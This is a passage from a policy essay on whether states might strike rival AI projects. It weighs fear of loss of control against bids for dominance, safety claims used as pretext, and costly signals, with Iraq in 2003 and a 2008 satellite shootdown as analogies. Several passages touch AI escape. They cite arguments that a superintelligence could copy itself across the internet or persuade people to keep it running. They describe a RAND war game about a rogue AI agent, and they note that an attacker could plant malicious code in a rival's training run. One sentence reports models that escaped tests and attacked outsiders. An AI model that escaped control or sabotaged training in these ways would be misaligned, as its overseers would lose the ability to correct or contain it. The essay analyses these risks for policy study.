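Wildeford and Delaney focus on whether anyone would believe a threat to strike an AI project. Governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable, and both attitudes would have to change for the threat to be credible. Even a cyberattack could be risky. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons, so Chinese leaders might choose to risk American dominance instead. The United States could also advance in steps too small for any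 one of them to seem worth a war.

#### The reply

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence, in which governments would have poor information about each other's projects and might attack by mistake, with or without a written doctrine. They also think there would be time to react. David Abecassis, another critic, had suggested that an intelligence recursion might last only days or weeks, but they say most projections allow months or years.

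They also don't think a threat needs a precise threshold. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. This is a fair point about ambiguity in general, but a state that attacks a power grid knows the act is hostile, while the developer of a new model may not realize that another state would see its work that way.

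They argue that threats can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. If rivals tie their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, the developer may choose safer ones. Otherwise it would have to spend time and money protecting its sites, which would slow it down. If it fortified them while rejecting inspections and negotiations, they say, other states would have ample proof of its "belligerent intentions" and could consider what to do next.

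That last inference is doubtful, because a state with no wish to dominate anyone would also protect its data centres if others threatened to bomb them. Mazarr, for example, wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure, and wants both countries to promise formally not to attack each other's projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States can get through the transition to AGI without a disaster, whoever gets there first. If the United States followed this advice for defensive reasons but turned down inspections to protect its secrets, China could read this as evidence of a bid for dominance.

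Resilience has another drawback for anyone who fears loss of control, because it protects reckless projects as well as careful ones. Burying a data centre lowers *r* for the attacker and so makes an attack less attractive, but it does not lower the attacker's estimate of the danger, and may raise it because the attacker can see less of the project.

### How could a strike make a catastrophe more likely?

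A government that attacked out of fear of an accident would want its rival to become more careful, but the attack could easily make the rival less careful.

After a strike, the rival would rebuild in places that were harder to find. It would also have good reason to stop publishing safety reports, keep foreign researchers away and treat any engineer who spoke to outsiders as a possible spy. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors monitoring its uranium after the attacks of 2025. An AI developer that responded the same way would hide evidence that might later have reassured the attacker, including evidence that it had improved.

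The attacked project would also be short of time and chips. Testing a model before using it takes both, and engineers who expected another attack next month would be under pressure to skip the tests. The attack might silence people inside the project who had argued for going more slowly, since their advice would now sound like the enemy's demand. The two governments could hardly go on exchanging accident reports or methods for controlling AI while one was bombing the other, so the project would lose help that might have made it safer.

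Quieter forms of sabotage carry their own danger. Delaney notes that an attacker might hide malicious code in a rival's training run, or merely claim to have done so, and that the rival might then be unable to trust its own models with sensitive work. This would suit a government that feared dominance, because a state can do little with AI it cannot trust. It would make little sense for a government that feared loss of control. The rival might miss the tampering, or notice it and use the model anyway, and its developers would then be relying on a system that they already understood poorly and that an attacker had altered.

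The earlier worked example shows how much these side effects matter. The attacker puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and would lose 100 in a catastrophe and 10 by striking. Suppose a strike ends the project permanently 30% of the time, and otherwise the rival rebuilds.

| Chance that the rival rebuilds | Chance of catastrophe if it does | Overall risk after the strike | What the strike saves | Worth a cost of 10? |
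|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30%, as careful as before | 21% | 9 | No |
| 70% | 40%, in a hurry | 28% | 2 | No |
| 40% | 40%, in a hurry | 16% | 14 | Yes |

With a 70% chance of rebuilding, the strike causes more harm than it prevents even if the rival is as careful as before, and if the rival rebuilds in haste, most of the remaining benefit is lost. In the last row, the rival is more likely to give up, perhaps because of a treaty signed after the shock of the attack. The strike then prevents more harm than it causes, even though a rebuilt project would be more dangerous.

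Delaney argues that if China were worried enough to attack American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own projects in return for an American slowdown, which would make it easier for Washington to agree to a settlement. But if China attacked and kept building, Delaney expects the United States to escalate. An attacker that sincerely feared catastrophe would therefore have a practical reason to stop its own project too, because its attack would otherwise be less likely to achieve anything.

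The evidence on these side effects is thin, since nobody has attacked an AI project to make the world safer. The nuclear cases suggest that secrecy is the most likely one. The claim about haste is more speculative. A project that had lost most of its chips might be too slow to be dangerous for years, and some governments would use that time well. Still, a strike without a settlement afterwards looks like a poor way to prevent an accident, because it leaves the same engineers less able to see what their system is doing and gives them a stronger reason to hurry.

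### What if the system had already escaped?

A government might prefer to wait and use force only if a rival lost control of its AI, when it would have no doubt about the danger. But by then, striking the data centre might no longer reduce that danger.

Rendall and colleagues argue that people could not simply pull the plug on a superintelligence, because it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. They conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. Destroying the machines it first ran on with a missile would do little once it had copied itself elsewhere.

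Players in Robot Insurgency, an exercise in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, were similarly pessimistic about responding to a less powerful system. They faced a large cyberattack that might have come from a rogue AI agent. Many thought that existing capabilities would be inadequate, and that if a rogue agent was responsible, it had already spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted to develop better defences before any such crisis.

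The players also stressed the need to find out quickly who was behind the attack. A government that mistook a rogue system for a foreign army might retaliate against a country that had lost control of its AI and needed help. It could also make the reverse mistake, because a state caught attacking another could blame a rogue agent. Bombing the rival's data centres at this stage would do little to stop the rogue system's copies and might destroy the machines and records that the rival's engineers needed to work out what had happened.

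This makes waiting less attractive and adds to the pressure for an early attack, when the evidence is at its weakest.

### How likely is an attack?

Delaney has put figures on it. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China is the one considering sabotage, and asks three questions:

- Would China expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence? (about 70%)
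- If so, would China act against American projects and delay them by at least six months? (about 60%)
- If it did, would the United States back down rather than risk a world war? (about 60%)

Multiplying the three answers gives about 25%, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that the whole sequence will happen and slow AI development by six months or more. The first two answers alone give a 42% chance of effective sabotage; the 25% is lower because it also requires the Americans to give in. The sabotage includes cyberattacks and covert damage, and Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use missiles than either of those. His figures therefore imply that a missile strike is far less likely than 42%, but they don't show how much less. They are one researcher's guesses, which he offers as a way of organising an argument. That argument does include the fear of an accident, which is one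 of his reasons for the 70%.

#### Burdette and Demelash

The most detailed study of the question is a RAND report based on the working paper by Burdette and Demelash. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the four variables on which it says preventive attacks depend:

1. what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects
2. how well the different ways of preventing it would work
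3. what they would cost
4. whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, including demands that the rival would make once it was stronger

The danger of an attack is greater if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and greatest if they also expect this to happen fast and to give the first state a lasting lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack. Clark concludes that advisers who explain to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to go to war over it.

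The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds war unlikely, but finds a preventive attack more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to stop a rival from getting one. One possible explanation is that a state with AGI has seen what the technology can do, and may have gained weapons that make an attack easier and more likely to succeed. A state without AGI has more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast of what AGI could do.

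None of the variables that Burdette and Demelash list covers loss of control, which enters the condition for a strike as *p* × *L*, the fear of an accident. Their second and third variables correspond to *r* and *W* in that condition, and the first and fourth describe the fear of dominance, *q* × *H*. They describe preventive attack as the act of a state that expects to become "vulnerable to predation by a hostile rival". A government that feared only its rival's carelessness might expect no predation and still want to attack.

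Their finding that war is unlikely is therefore mostly about fear of dominance. A second motive could only make an attack more likely, but perhaps not by much, because the practical obstacles are the same whatever the attacker fears. The finding about monopolies is harder to apply to fear of an accident. A state that feared an accident would normally worry most about whichever project was furthest ahead. If that project was its own, this fear would explain an attack on those behind only if the state trusted its own engineers far more than its rivals' engineers.

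#### Would leaders believe in the danger?

Katzke and Futerman expect a state that is losing the race to consider attacking, because it too believes that superintelligence will decide who holds power. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they concluded that such a race would threaten international stability more than the nuclear one. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and call escalation unavoidable if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Russia, unlike China, would have little prospect of catching up on its own.

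Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They point to the nuclear danger and leaders' likely complacency, and add that eliminating a rival's programme might not be feasible and that it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work. But they make an exception for a rival whose leading systems are evidently going through an intelligence explosion, because nobody could then call superintelligence science fiction, and waiting would look much more dangerous.

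The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Katzke and Futerman reason from what a state would do if it believed in superintelligence, while Rendall and colleagues ask whether its leaders would believe in it. Both accounts imply that the risk of attack grows as that belief spreads. Mazarr, who expects AI to improve in many small and uneven steps, doubts that leaders will ever face a single moment at which they must attack or lose. He reads most reports as suggesting that Chinese experts see a gradual competition, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. He accepts that a sharp threshold could change this.

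Greater certainty about a rival's AI project may not make a strike less likely. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays that disagree about whether the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI or in the race itself. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that uncertainty makes miscalculation more likely, and that reaching AGI sooner could therefore be stabilising. For Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, certainty could trigger the attack. The effect presumably depends on what a government learns. It can relax if it learns that its rival is a year behind, but learning that the rival's AI is redesigning itself every week, with nobody checking the results, would remove the doubt that had kept it from attacking.

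### What do war games add?

Players in a war game act as a government that has to decide quickly, and they may behave differently from the rational states in a model. RAND has run war games under the name Infinite Potential. Girven, who works on the project, counts 52 two-hour sessions, which used nine crisis scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. Sessions therefore averaged about 13 players, who included policymakers, researchers and people from the technology industry.

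The players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. According to RAND, someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The players hear about a crisis, work out what it means for national security, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action. RAND ran Robot Insurgency, the exercise about the possible rogue agent, four times.

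A different scenario, Two Moonshots, bears more directly on preventive attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that players in this exercise who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage urged more aggressive responses. This agrees with Burdette and Demelash's claim that beliefs about AGI drive the risk. The finding comes from people discussing a dilemma, so it is not just a result of how someone set the payoffs in a model.

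Still, this is modest evidence. The players who believed in a first-mover advantage may already have been more hawkish, in which case the belief did not cause their advice. An "aggressive response" may also fall well short of bombing. The players advise an American president, so the exercise is little evidence of how China would decide, and two hours gives them little time to reconsider a bad idea. The scenario also gives them facts that real officials would be arguing about. The share of players who favoured force in these exercises does not give a probability of war.

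Formal models give some idea of which assumptions lead to sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as two players in a series of games. In the simplest, a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both would enjoy the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and new weapons from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each makes matters worse. The result for repeated play is slightly surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating.

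Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to the model. This supports the hopeful view that a shared danger restrains states, but, as with Abraham and colleagues' model, the two sides may disagree about how large the danger is.

### An attack during another war

An attack on an AI project may be most likely in a war that began over something else. Delaney thinks attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were fighting over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make that war more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The war would also disrupt the supply of chips that a damaged project needed to rebuild, so *r* might be higher than in peacetime.

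A war already under way would remove much of what deters a strike in peacetime. A government that would never start a war over a rival's data centres might target them once one had begun, as Iran did in the Gulf and as Britain did with the heavy water plant in Norway. It would still have to consider whether the rival might respond with nuclear weapons, particularly if the rival believed that its AI was its best hope of surviving the war. Officials who had worried about the project for years might sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe, while generals on the same side wanted to destroy the data centres because they were helping the enemy to fight.

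## How can safety language serve a bid for dominance?

AI safety would make an unusually good pretext (a stated reason that is not the actual motive) for bombing a rival's data centres. The attacking government would have to tell the world why it had acted. If some of its officials wanted to prevent a catastrophe and some of its generals wanted to weaken an enemy, it would almost certainly say it had acted to prevent a catastrophe.

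### Why is the claim so cheap?

A government risks almost nothing by saying that a rival's AI project endangers everyone. Other countries can't easily contradict it, because they usually know even less than the accuser about the rival's precautions. Experts also disagree so widely about the risk of losing control of AI that any government can find respected scientists who share its alarm and have no part in its ambitions.

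A government that attacks a rival's AI project wins more sympathy by citing safety than by saying it wants to stay ahead. If it says the AI might have killed people in other countries too, it can ask those countries for thanks instead of asking them to accept a war for its own benefit. That could determine whether allies lend it bases or impose sanctions.

Stopping a rival helps the leading state whatever its motive. If the United States destroyed China's best data centres purely out of concern for humanity, it would still end up further ahead. RAND found that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the most likely attacker would also gain the most if others believed it was acting for safety.

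A listener learns little when a government says it attacked for safety, because sincere and insincere governments would say much the same thing. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 out of 100 attackers mainly feared a catastrophe and 70 mainly wanted dominance. All 30 in the first group cite safety, and so do 63 of the 70 in the second. An observer who hears the claim should raise the probability that the attacker is sincere from 30% to 30/93, or about 32%.

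Events after the attack might not expose a lie either. If no catastrophe follows, that outcome fits both the attacker's claim that the attack prevented one and critics' claim that there was never any danger.

### Pretext, mixed motives and convenient belief

A government's safety language could have at least three explanations, though a suspicious observer tends to assume that the government either means what it says or is lying.

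Leaders can knowingly use safety as a pretext. They privately think the chance of an accident is negligible, but they attack to keep their lead and tell the public that the rival's system was about to escape. By their own estimate, *p* × *L* in the condition for a strike is close to zero, and they act because they fear the rival's dominance or hope to achieve their own.

Leaders with mixed motives believe the safety claim and also want the advantage. In the earlier example, fear of catastrophe contributed 5 and fear of dominance 6, against a cost of 10. A government in that position could truthfully say it feared a catastrophe, and would mislead people only by leaving out its fear of dominance.

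Convenient belief is harder to detect. The leaders sincerely think the danger is great, but partly because it suits them. Suppose ten analysts give honest estimates of the chance that a rival's project ends in catastrophe. Eight put it below 10% and two put it at 30%. A defence minister who has wanted to hit the project for years invites only those two to brief the cabinet. The cabinet hears 30%, which is above the attacker's 20% threshold in the earlier example, and votes to attack. Most of the ministers who voted believed they were preventing a catastrophe, and the defence minister may have believed that the two were the best analysts.

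Leaders who believe a rival's AI program is dangerous because the belief suits their ambitions probably deserve more attention than leaders who lie about the danger. Inventing a danger requires many people to keep a secret, but ambitious leaders can convince themselves of one just by favoring briefings that support it. A rival will also struggle to correct this bias with reassuring evidence, because the officials who might have listened will no longer be involved in the decision.

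### A plan to stop China

In August 2026, an American report showed how easily a reader can suspect one motive behind another. Jacob Stokes, who had advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice president, examined how AGI might affect competition with China in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He doesn't predict that AGI will arrive. He assumes a world in which it is imminent or already exists, and lists five ways in which it could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

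1. faster economic growth
2. influence over what people around the world read and hear
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the others

Loss of control is therefore only one of several listed factors that could make a country stronger or weaker. Stokes also cautions that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and weapons, and might fail.

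His recommendations include a scenario exercise in which officials would work out "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep AGI out of Chinese hands. He also recommends opening diplomatic channels with China on AI, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

The controversial passages describe what a country that had fallen behind could do. It could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, his reason is that governments already half accept cyberattacks as normal behaviour short of war. He calls missiles and bombs the final option, with the greatest danger of escalation. On feasibility, Wilkins (2026),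 in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as noting that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". He adds that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

#### Did he propose an attack?

Press accounts differ on what Stokes proposes. TechRadar's headline says he tells the United States to bomb Chinese data centres, and the article wrongly says he regards AGI as inevitable. Wilkins describes a call to prepare for military strikes. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes wants Washington to assess what intelligence it would need to justify increasingly aggressive action.

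In the sentences quoted in the press, Stokes ranks the options by how dangerous they are but does not tell anyone to use them. He recommends a rehearsal. But officials who spend two days working out when and how the United States might intervene may forget to ask whether it should. Working out which buildings to hit, and what evidence would justify hitting them, also makes an attack easier, even if the government only meant to be ready.

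Stokes's grounds look much more like fear of dominance than fear of an accident. The exercise is about stopping China from developing AGI, whether or not the Chinese project is careless. The advice to steal the technology also suggests this, since a government that expected a Chinese system to escape its makers would have little reason to want one of its own. It might want a copy to study, but Stokes presents the theft as a way to catch up. He is open about the competition, so the report is not itself a pretext, but a government could use it as one. An official who ordered a strike for American primacy could cite the fourth item on the list and say the reason was loss of control.

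### The Chinese reply

Global Times, a newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party, responded within days. Its editorial called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It argued that American efforts to contain Chinese technology had slipped "from a contest over rules into fantasies of force", and that once a country could label another's supercomputers or power grids a strategic threat, no digital infrastructure would be safe. The Chinese news site Guancha turned the charge of recklessness on the people who wanted to stop an AI project, using the words "reckless in the extreme" in its headline. It complained that the Americans had made a hypothetical technology a reason to attack civilian facilities.

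The editorial stressed how close CNAS is to power. Kurt Campbell, who co-founded it in 2007, later coordinated White House policy on the Indo-Pacific. The editorial was fair about CNAS's influence but made it sound more united than it is. Nine months earlier, CNAS had promoted a commentary in The Dispatch (2025) that recommended humility about AGI because nobody knows whether it is possible or what it would do. The commentary listed military preemption among the proposals that warranted such caution.

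Global Times also has an interest in the matter, because if every American worry about Chinese AI is containment in disguise, China need not answer any of them. The editorial doesn't address whether an AGI might escape its developers' control. An accusation of pretext is nearly as easy to make as a claim of safety, because outsiders can't see the motive behind either.

#### Could China use the same argument?

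TechRadar asks whether China may bomb American data centres if the United States may bomb Chinese ones on the grounds that AGI in Chinese hands would be dangerous. The article adds that American companies built the models that escaped from tests and attacked outsiders.

The condition for a strike applies to any attacker, and Beijing could cite at least as much evidence as Washington that it has been met. American companies are ahead, so they are closer to whatever China fears. A Chinese planner could apply the argument for intervention against China to the United States with few changes.

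An American could reply that the two cases differ because the governments are different. On this view, a country with a free press and independent courts is more likely to discover its laboratories' mistakes, and other countries have less to fear from its power. In a Carnegie Endowment interview, former US defence official Colin Kahl said a major concern was that Chinese dominance would spread models "with CCP characteristics" that were not conducive to the American way of life.

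Some of this reply is relevant to safety, since a developer that has to admit its accidents may learn from them, but most of it is about who should hold power. Kahl's concern would remain even if Chinese engineers had solved every problem of control, because a perfectly obedient Chinese model could spread the party's values even further. Someone may reasonably prefer American to Chinese dominance for that reason, but this is a preference about dominance, and Chinese leaders can't be expected to share it. They can still use the first half of the argument for themselves.

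### The same suspicion over computer chips

The two countries had already spent years in a milder version of this dispute. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Officials said China could use the chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said in a speech that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. A Chinese reader could conclude from the speech that the officials' reasons were an excuse for preserving that lead.

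General concern about dangerous AI contributed to this policy. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by 2018 researchers interested in safety had identified computing power as a way to govern AI. In 2021 and 2022, an early focus on preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI narrowed to China, an authoritarian state that might misuse it or gain an advantage by reaching AGI first. This could happen without anyone lying. The policy community seems to have adopted a convenient belief, since chips were something the American government could control and China was the competitor it already worried about.

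By April 2025, CNAS (2025) was presenting catastrophic risks as one of four areas in which competition between the United States and China could alter the world. There are good reasons to study catastrophe and rivalry together, but doing so would make it harder for a reader in Beijing to tell which concern was driving the recommendations.

China makes the accusation openly in its official statements. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to always remain under human control, and also opposes "technological monopolies", exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. These statements also mix safety with China's own interests, since a country that can't buy the best chips would like the rules on AI safety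 to include a right to buy them. Chinese officials who call for cooperation may want to reduce the danger, get the chips or both.

#### The American answer

American officials replied that the controls were narrow. In April 2023, Sullivan described them as tailored measures and denied that they were the "technology blockade" Beijing complained of. On this account, China could still buy most goods and most chips, and the United States was refusing only to supply the tools for weapons that might one day be aimed at Americans. This defends the controls on ordinary national security grounds. It has little to do with the risk of losing control of AI, and slowing only China would be an odd way to reduce that risk when the leading laboratories are in the United States.

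Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, connected safety to a lead over rivals in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Interpretability is research into what happens inside a model, which might let developers see what goals it has acquired. Amodei argued that if democracies had a clear lead, they could use part of it to do this research before building the most powerful systems. A country could pause for six months and stay ahead if its nearest rival were two years behind, but not if the rival were only one month behind.

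The argument is sound in showing that a person may want a lead for the sake of safety, but it justifies the lead only if the leader uses it to slow down. A developer that is two years ahead and keeps running at full speed has gained dominance but no safety. The leader would have to decide when to slow down, and would then have the same reasons to delay as developers have now. Amodei also has an interest in this argument, since his company competes with Chinese developers.

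Under Donald Trump, the American government has largely stopped using safety as a justification. A January 2025 executive order made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In December 2025, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. Officials would be unlikely to allow such sales if they thought that Chinese AI might soon kill everyone. The charge that safety is a pretext for dominance therefore fits the chip controls rather badly, because American leaders have said that they want to be ahead and have given up some of that lead for revenue.

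If the US government spent years calling for dominance in AI and then bombed a Chinese AI project, saying it was protecting humanity, few people in China would believe that explanation, even if it were true.

### Iraq, 2003

The invasion of Iraq is the best-known modern case of a war whose official reason proved false. American leaders said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear programme. An intelligence estimate of October 2002 supported these claims, although the State Department's analysts dissented on the nuclear one. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003.

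One piece of evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely for ordinary rockets, and the experts turned out to be right. In September 2002, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on television that the tubes were "only really suited" to nuclear weapons programmes. Some analysts agreed with her, but the audience did not hear about the ones who disagreed. The defence minister in the invented example did roughly the same thing.

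The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam had hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended, which gave defenders of the war an argument. A commission that President George W. Bush appointed found in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgements, but its mandate did not cover how politicians used them. In 2008 a majority of the Senate's intelligence committee concluded that Bush and other officials had presented some claims as facts when the intelligence did not support them.

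The Bush administration may have believed its mistaken claims about Iraq, and scholars still disagree about why it invaded. The historian Joseph Stieb, reviewing the literature after twenty years, divides it into a security school and a hegemony school. Melvyn Leffler, in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), belongs to the security school. He interviewed many of the officials and argues that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 Bush truly feared another, perhaps with weapons from Iraq. Ahsan Butt, in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), belongs to the hegemony school. He argues that the administration wanted to show the world that American power was intact, and that beating the Taliban in Afghanistan was too small a demonstration.

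Both schools can explain the false claims about weapons, since a frightened government would believe bad evidence and an ambitious one would use it. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, made the two motives harder to separate in a May 2003 interview. He said officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason for war because it was the one issue everyone could agree on, and he named terrorism and Saddam's treatment of Iraqis as other concerns. That sounds like a coalition with mixed motives choosing its best argument. A coalition that wanted to attack an AI project would probably choose the same way, and generals, scientists and allies could agree most easily on safety.

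An AI case would also be much harder to settle than Iraq. Investigators in Iraq could search for weapons stockpiles and find none, but even if investigators recovered a set of weights from a bombed data centre, experts would disagree about what the model would have become.

### The satellite with the toxic fuel

In 2008 the United States cited safety as its reason for shooting down one of its own spy satellites, an act that looked to others like a weapons test. It had lost contact with the satellite, USA-193, soon after launching it in December 2006, and the satellite was about to fall out of orbit with roughly 450 kilograms of hydrazine, a poisonous rocket fuel, on board. On 14 February officials announced that the navy would try to destroy it because the fuel tank might reach the ground intact and release gas over an area of about two football fields. Six days later a ship in the Pacific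 hit the satellite with a modified missile-defence interceptor.

Russia's defence ministry suggested that the stated danger was a cover for testing an anti-satellite weapon. The timing encouraged this view, because China had destroyed one of its own satellites thirteen months earlier, and China and Russia had proposed a treaty against weapons in space two days before the American announcement. Falling spacecraft had never killed anyone, and most of the earth's surface is ocean or nearly empty. The physicist Yousaf Butt later argued that the tank would probably have broken up on the way down.

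The Americans had a reasonable defence. They gave public warning, which China had not done before its 2007 test, and they hit the satellite so low that most of the debris burned up within weeks, while debris from the Chinese test stayed in orbit for years. It may also be worth spending tens of millions of dollars to avoid a small chance of poisoning a town.

The public record doesn't settle the officials' motive, but the motive hardly mattered to other countries, which now knew that an American ship could shoot down a satellite. Similarly, an attack on an AI project would show other governments that the attacker was able and willing to destroy their data centres, even if fear of an accident were the only reason for the attack. A state that wanted dominance would benefit from that demonstration, so onlookers would suspect that it was the purpose of the attack.

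### Can a pretext tie its user's hands?

The legal scholar Ryan Goodman's work on humanitarian intervention suggests that a false safety claim might restrain the government that makes it. *Humanitarian Intervention and Pretexts for War* (2006) responds to the common objection that if states could lawfully use force to stop atrocities, aggressors would use atrocities as an excuse. Goodman argued that an aggressor who adopted this excuse might become less likely to go to war.

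Leaders have to explain a coming war to their own public, and the explanation shapes what the public expects, whether or not it is sincere. If a leader says the quarrel is about territory or national honour, people grow angrier and compromise starts to look like surrender. If the leader says it is about saving civilians, the target can respond by treating them better. The leader may then have to accept the improvement, because that was the stated aim, and would find it awkward to annex a province afterwards.

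The argument has some force when applied to AI. A government that accuses its rival of carelessness loses its excuse if the rival shuts down the dangerous training run or lets inspectors in. The accuser's own citizens may also ask why their laboratories are building a technology that their government says could kill everyone. A government that openly demanded to stay ahead would face neither problem, since the rival could satisfy it only by falling behind.

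Outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI project has become safe, whereas they can often tell whether a massacre has stopped. An accuser who doesn't want to be satisfied can say that the inspectors missed a site or that the new precautions are inadequate, and might be right. Naming a checkable condition in advance, such as shutting down particular data centres, would constrain the accuser more, so a government looking for a pretext would prefer to stay vague.

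The Iraq war is discouraging on this point. Saddam let inspectors return in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Iraq was also destroying missiles that exceeded the permitted range. By Goodman's logic this should have weakened the case for war, and in much of the world it did, but the United States invaded less than two weeks later. The justification constrained the US government only afterwards, when it had to search for the weapons and publish the result. Goodman was writing about tendencies, so one war doesn't refute him, and the case for invading Iraq was mainly about security rather than humanitarian rescue.

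That last difference may count most against applying his argument to AI. People will usually make only limited sacrifices to save strangers, so a leader who promises a humanitarian war has in effect promised a restrained one. A leader who went to war to stop a reckless AI project would promise to save his own citizens as well as everyone else. That claim sounds as benign as a rescue, but it can justify as much violence as a war for survival. It might also win over people who would have opposed a war for dominance, and so make the war more likely.

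## What evidence would separate catastrophe prevention from a war for dominance?

Any government can say that it attacked to prevent a catastrophe, so observers learn more from what it is willing to give up. Such a sacrifice can be a costly signal, an act that reveals a state's motive because a state with a different motive would be unwilling to do the same.

Suppose a government wants other countries to believe that it fears a catastrophe, since they might then lend it bases or refrain from sanctions. Their belief is worth 10 to it. (All the figures in these examples are invented.) It can earn that belief by shutting down its most advanced AI project. If it really fears a catastrophe, it loses 4 by doing this, mostly in business for its AI companies. If it wants dominance, it loses 15, because it was counting on that project to get it. The sincere government shuts the project down and comes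 out 6 ahead. The government that wants dominance would end up 5 behind, so it keeps the project running and puts up with the suspicion.

The act can distinguish the two governments only if they would lose different amounts by doing it. If a shutdown meant a loss of 4 for each of them, both would do it, and if it meant a loss of 15 for each, neither would.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs by paying at once, for example to mobilise troops. Or they can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, usually because their own public would punish them.

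Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, applies costly signals to states that want to reassure each other. He finds that reassurance can work if trustworthy states will take more risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones. In a 2005 book he uses the end of the Cold War as an example. Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would unilaterally cut its forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader who planned to invade West Germany would have wanted to keep those tanks.

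Some evidence suggests that people respond to such signals. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's methods influenced how they judged a state's resolve. That study concerned threats, and reassurance may be harder. Kim's *Quick on the Draw* (2022), a survey experiment on the American public, found that people take another state's aggressive acts as evidence of deep hostility but are sceptical of other signals. A government that had just bombed a data centre would therefore find it hard to convince anyone that it meant well.

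### Why belief may be worth more to an insincere state

The opening example assumes that both governments gain equally from being believed, which may be too generous. *Demonstrating Restraint* models a state that is about to gain the power to dominate a rival and wants to persuade the rival not to attack first. Suppose the state would lose 30 if attacked, and dominating the rival would be worth 50 to an aggressive state but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained state would pay up to 30 for the rival's trust, to avoid the attack. The aggressive state would pay up to 80, because it would avoid the same loss and also gain 50 from dominance. Any expense large enough to deter the aggressive state would also deter the restrained one, so the rival cannot tell them apart by spending alone.

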